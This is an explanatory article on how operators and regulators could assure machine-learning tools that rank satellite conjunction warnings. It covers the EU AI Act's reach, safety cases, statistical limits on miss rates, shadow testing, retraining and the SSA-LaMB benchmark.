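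EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint standard for developing and approving aircraft systems that use AI. The standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, would give developers and regulators a common process.

No authority approves collision-warning tools the way EASA approves aircraft equipment, so an operator could adopt the methods but not the approval process. Aviation also has far more events to learn from. The EUROCONTROL report on cockpit collision alarms used 1,176 instructions from one year of radar data, while ESA's public data contain only 30 conjunctions with a final Pc of at least 1 in 10,000.

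### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act probably covers a machine-learning model that sorts collision warnings, but probably doesn't treat it as high-risk in most cases. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. A neural network fits that definition, but conventional software that applies equations written by people probably doesn't, even if it fires a satellite's thrusters. The Act excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes.

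The EU AI Act puts obligations on providers and users of high-risk systems (Via Satellite, *August 2024 Issue*, 2024). The first of two routes into that class is for safety components of products already covered by certain EU product laws. Fieldfisher's *EU adopts new AI Act* gives radio equipment in satellite ground stations as a possible example, and Squire Patton Boggs' *Aerospace Industry* (2026) discusses the route for aerospace products. The listed laws cover radio equipment and civil aircraft but not spacecraft. A program that reads CDMs on an office computer is unlikely to qualify by this route because it is not part of a radio.

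The second route depends on how people use the system. It covers safety components in the operation of "critical digital infrastructure", for which the Act refers to another EU law. That law lists space separately from digital infrastructure, which suggests that a tool protecting a weather satellite isn't covered. But it counts public communications networks as digital infrastructure, so a tool protecting a broadband constellation might be. The Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, which fairly describes collision avoidance.

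Even then, a provider could argue that its system is exempt, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment and do not pose a significant risk of harm. Sorting a list of conjunctions for an analyst might qualify, but deleting conjunctions from the list probably would not. No court appears to have ruled on this.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk tool would need risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. The Act doesn't set an acceptable miss rate for collision warnings, so the provider would have to justify one. Squire Patton Boggs listed August 2026 and August 2027 as the start dates for the high-risk duties, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to systems that are high-risk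 because of product law.

### A safety case for a sorting model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An operator could write one for a learned model before any law requires one. Suppose an operator has 20 satellites and wants a model to rank new conjunctions in the order its analysts should open them. The model cannot delete a conjunction, change its calculated collision probability or start a manoeuvre.

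Because dangerous conjunctions are so rare, a claim that describes the harm to avoid would be more useful than "The model is accurate." For example: "Within the stated limits, using the model does not increase the share of dangerous conjunctions that an analyst first opens less than two days before closest approach." Two days is about how far ahead ESA plans possible manoeuvres. "Dangerous" should include conjunctions whose final Pc is at least 1 in 10,000 and critically diluted ones, whose Pc would pass that threshold if the uncertainty shrank. If diluted conjunctions were left out, the model could pass its test by ranking poorly tracked debris last.

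The claim holds only within operating limits, which might look like this:

| Condition | Invented limit |
|---|---|
| Satellites | The operator's own 20, between 600 and 800 km |
| Time to closest approach | Two to seven days |
| Last observation of the other object | Within the past 48 hours |
| Covariance | Present, and not a default value |
| Relative speed | At least 1 km per second |
| Space weather | Within the range of the training data, with no storm forecast |

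If a conjunction falls outside any limit, the tool should show no rating and put the conjunction where the physics calculation would have put it. The operator should also report how often this happens, because a model that rates only the easiest tenth of conjunctions may be safe but saves little work.

Much of the argument depends on the fallback. Conventional software could send every conjunction that has a Pc above 1 in 100,000 or is critically diluted to an analyst the same day, whatever the model's ranking. Engineers can test such a rule completely by feeding it values on both sides of each limit, so ordinary software standards are adequate for it. The rule also keeps the model's estimate separate from the authority to dismiss a conjunction, in line with Oktenli's proposal.

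The model could still cause harm if a low rating led an analyst to skim the data on a conjunction. The safety case therefore needs a trial in which analysts work with some deliberately wrong ratings. The results of their training can also be part of the evidence.

The operator must also describe its data. It should test the model on events that occurred after those used for training and, where possible, on different pieces of debris. It should count the dangerous events by altitude, type of object and level of solar activity, because even a large dataset can have none in some categories. It should also reconstruct the conjunctions that ended in a manoeuvre.

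Finally, the operator should compare the model with sorting conjunctions by their latest probability of collision (Pc). If the model neither identifies additional dangerous conjunctions nor saves time, it has no benefit to offset the added risk.

### How many dangerous events are enough?

Recall is the hardest part to prove because dangerous events are so rare. Suppose the model misses a share m of them. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n events is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

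(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − m) = −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n.

| Dangerous events in the test | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | about 10% |
| 30 | 1 | about 15% |
| 100 | 0 | about 3% |
| 300 | 0 | about 1% |
| 300 | 1 | about 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | about 0.1% |

Catching all 30 of the most dangerous events in ESA's data would therefore show only that a model misses fewer than about one in ten such events. ESA recorded those 30 over about five years. At that rate, recording 300 would take about 50 years, though ESA left out events in which the satellite had already moved.

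A perfect score on 300 events is also difficult to achieve. A model with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 2,800. An operator could decide in advance to accept one miss, but would then need about 475 events to support the same 1% limit.

The events must also be independent, and conjunctions often are not. Several messages about one conjunction count as one event. Separate conjunctions may also involve the same fragment, which the model may misjudge every time. Suppose 300 events involve 60 fragments with five passes each, and the model's errors on the same fragment have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of events by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The 300 events then count as about 100 independent ones, and a perfect score supports an error-rate limit no lower than 3%.

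The acceptable limit on the model's miss rate depends on the fallback. A 10% miss rate would be unacceptable if the model alone decided what analysts saw. If conventional software still showed an analyst each dangerous conjunction, a miss by the model would matter only when the analyst also overlooked the conjunction. The students in Skitka's experiment missed about 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce. If analysts did the same, a 10% limit on the model's misses would give a combined limit of about 4%. If they overlooked only one in ten, the combined limit would be 1%. For this limited use, with the conventional software still in place, 30 real events and a good trial with analysts might be enough to begin cautiously.

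### Simulated, pooled and shadow evidence

Simulation can supply as many dangerous events as a test needs, including rare combinations such as a storm that arrives just after the last observation of a fragment. It is better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare, because a perfect result shows only that the model works on conjunctions like the simulated ones. Suppose 5% of real dangerous events involve something the simulation leaves out, such as observations assigned to the wrong object, and the model misses half of those. Its real miss rate is then at least 2.5%, even if it made no errors on a million simulated events.

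Operators could also pool their data. Ten operators with 30 dangerous events each would have 300 between them. But a good average may hide a bad result for one operator. If the model missed three of one operator's 30 events and none of the other 270, its overall miss rate would be 1%, but that operator's would be 10%. Operators in different orbits meet different debris, and they may define a dangerous event differently. When two active satellites approach each other, both operators may submit the same conjunction, and the test would then count it twice. Many operators also depend on the same US military tracking, so pooling does not remove errors in that source.

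In shadow running, the model rates live conjunctions but nobody acts on its ratings. The operator later compares the ratings with what happened. This tests the model on real messages, including late and incomplete ones, without putting a satellite at risk.

How long shadow running takes depends on the orbit. In Hejduk and Snow's figures, a NASA spacecraft between 600 and 800 km had about 2.1 dangerous conjunctions a year, including critically diluted ones. At that rate, the hypothetical operator with 20 satellites would see about 42 a year, so it would need about nine months to collect 30 and about seven years to collect 300. Between 350 and 500 km, where each spacecraft had about 12 a year, 20 satellites would collect 300 in about 15 months. The real times would be longer because the operating limits would exclude some of these events.

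At either rate, a fleet the size of Starlink would collect 300 within a week, but all of them would come from one short period of solar activity, so they would reveal little about how the model performs in a storm. Even a large fleet therefore has to run the test long enough to include different conditions.

Shadow running has two other weaknesses. Analysts still have to reconstruct any close approach that a manoeuvre prevented, and because they don't see the tool's ratings, the test can't show whether they would trust the tool too much. A sensible plan would use simulation to look for failures, pooled data to estimate recall, and shadow running to check that the result holds for the operator's own satellites.

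### Calibration, failures and retraining

Some models give each conjunction a probability of becoming dangerous, and the operator has to check that these probabilities are calibrated. The lowest probabilities matter most, because analysts use them to decide what can wait, but they are also hard to check. Among 1,000 conjunctions given a probability of 1 in 1,000, one should become dangerous on average. If none does, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 such conjunctions, none of them dangerous.

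Engineers can test how the tool handles faulty or missing data without waiting for rare events, because they can create the faults themselves. They can delete a covariance, insert a default value, repeat an old message, change metres to kilometres or cut off the data. In each case, the tool should withhold its rating, display the reason and return to the physics-based order. A tool that confidently reports "low risk" in response to a broken message should fail the test, even if the conjunction happens to be harmless.

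After approval, the operator has to watch for a decline in performance. With 42 dangerous conjunctions a year, a model that misses 1% would miss one about every two and a half years. If the miss rate rose to 10%, it would miss one about every three months. A rule that suspends the model after two misses within six months would, in a given half-year, have about a 2% chance of suspending a model with a 1% miss rate and about a 62% chance of suspending one with a 10% miss rate. Because this rule would often be slow to catch a serious decline, the operator should also watch measures that change daily, such as the share of conjunctions outside the limits and the average rating.

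Approval should apply to one fixed version of the model, including its training data and cut-offs. A retrained model needs new approval because it may perform better overall but miss events that the old one caught. Repeating the old tests helps find these misses, but developers who keep testing new versions on the same events can pass by luck. If 20 versions each had a true miss rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would catch all 300 events in a test. The final test should therefore include dangerous events that the developers have never seen. New sensors, a new message format or a move to another orbit should also trigger a review.

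### SSA-LaMB

A shared benchmark could spare operators from designing every test themselves. Northumbria University's *AI research to keep satellites safe from collisions* (2026) announced one in May, the Space Situational Awareness Language Model Benchmark (SSA-LaMB). The university is working on it with the University of Sheffield and two companies, 3S Northumbria and ExoAnalytic Solutions. It plans to release all the data and tools openly so that researchers without access to classified data can use them. The project is one of four sharing £400,000, and the announcement includes no results.

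Wai Lok Woo, who leads the project, says that "AI systems that cannot honestly communicate uncertainty pose real operational risks". A benchmark that penalised confident answers based on old tracking data would address this weakness. But SSA-LaMB tests language models, whereas ESA and NASA tried sorting warnings with decision trees and other numerical methods. A good score might show that a language model can explain a CDM, but it would not establish the recall of a model that ranks conjunctions.

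The announcement also overstates some of its case. Woo refers to more than 144,000 "emergency manoeuvres" a year, but that number matches Starlink's count for the six months to May 2025. Most of those manoeuvres responded to very low risks. Northumbria University says no standardised benchmark exists for AI in collision avoidance, but ESA's competition provided public data and a common score for forecasting collision risk. Its test set was unusual, however. Liu (2026) has also proposed a space benchmark for language models that covers spacecraft behaviour and intent.

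### Do learned tools need their own standard?

There is a good case that existing standards are enough for a sorting tool. If conventional software checks every conjunction, engineers can verify that software under ECSS rules and treat the model as a convenience. Many dangerous failures are also unrelated to machine learning. SpaceX attributed most of its unsuccessful manoeuvres to poor forecasts for the other object, which no standard for neural networks would improve. It would be odd to demand strict proof that a model works when the CDM standard requires no particular accuracy in the data the model uses. *AI Can Flag Orbital Risk. The Harder Task Is Trustworthy Collision Assessment* (2026), a guest article for SpaceWatch.GLOBAL, lists reliable orbital data, validated models and coordination between operators as the requirements for AI-assisted assessment. Conventional warnings need reliable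 data and coordination just as much.

The opposing argument is that ordinary standards can make weak evidence look strong. A supplier could promise 99% accuracy, document its software perfectly and still deliver a model that never detects a dangerous conjunction. Large agencies have specialists who would notice this, but a company with two satellites may not have any. Existing space standards also have no binding rule on when a retrained model needs retesting.

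For a model that only sorts, a short agreed list of evidence would solve most of this. Suppliers would state how many independent dangerous events they used, how they defined them, how many the model missed and the resulting upper limit on the miss rate. They would also give the model's operating limits and the result of sorting by the latest Pc alone. ESA, NASA or a standards body could publish the list without new legislation, and customers could include it in their contracts.

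A binding standard becomes much more important if a model can remove conjunctions from view or start manoeuvres, because the fallback no longer catches its mistakes. Such a standard could copy aviation's process. Aviation can't supply data on dangerous conjunctions, so operators would also have to share their records, including those of conjunctions they avoided by moving.
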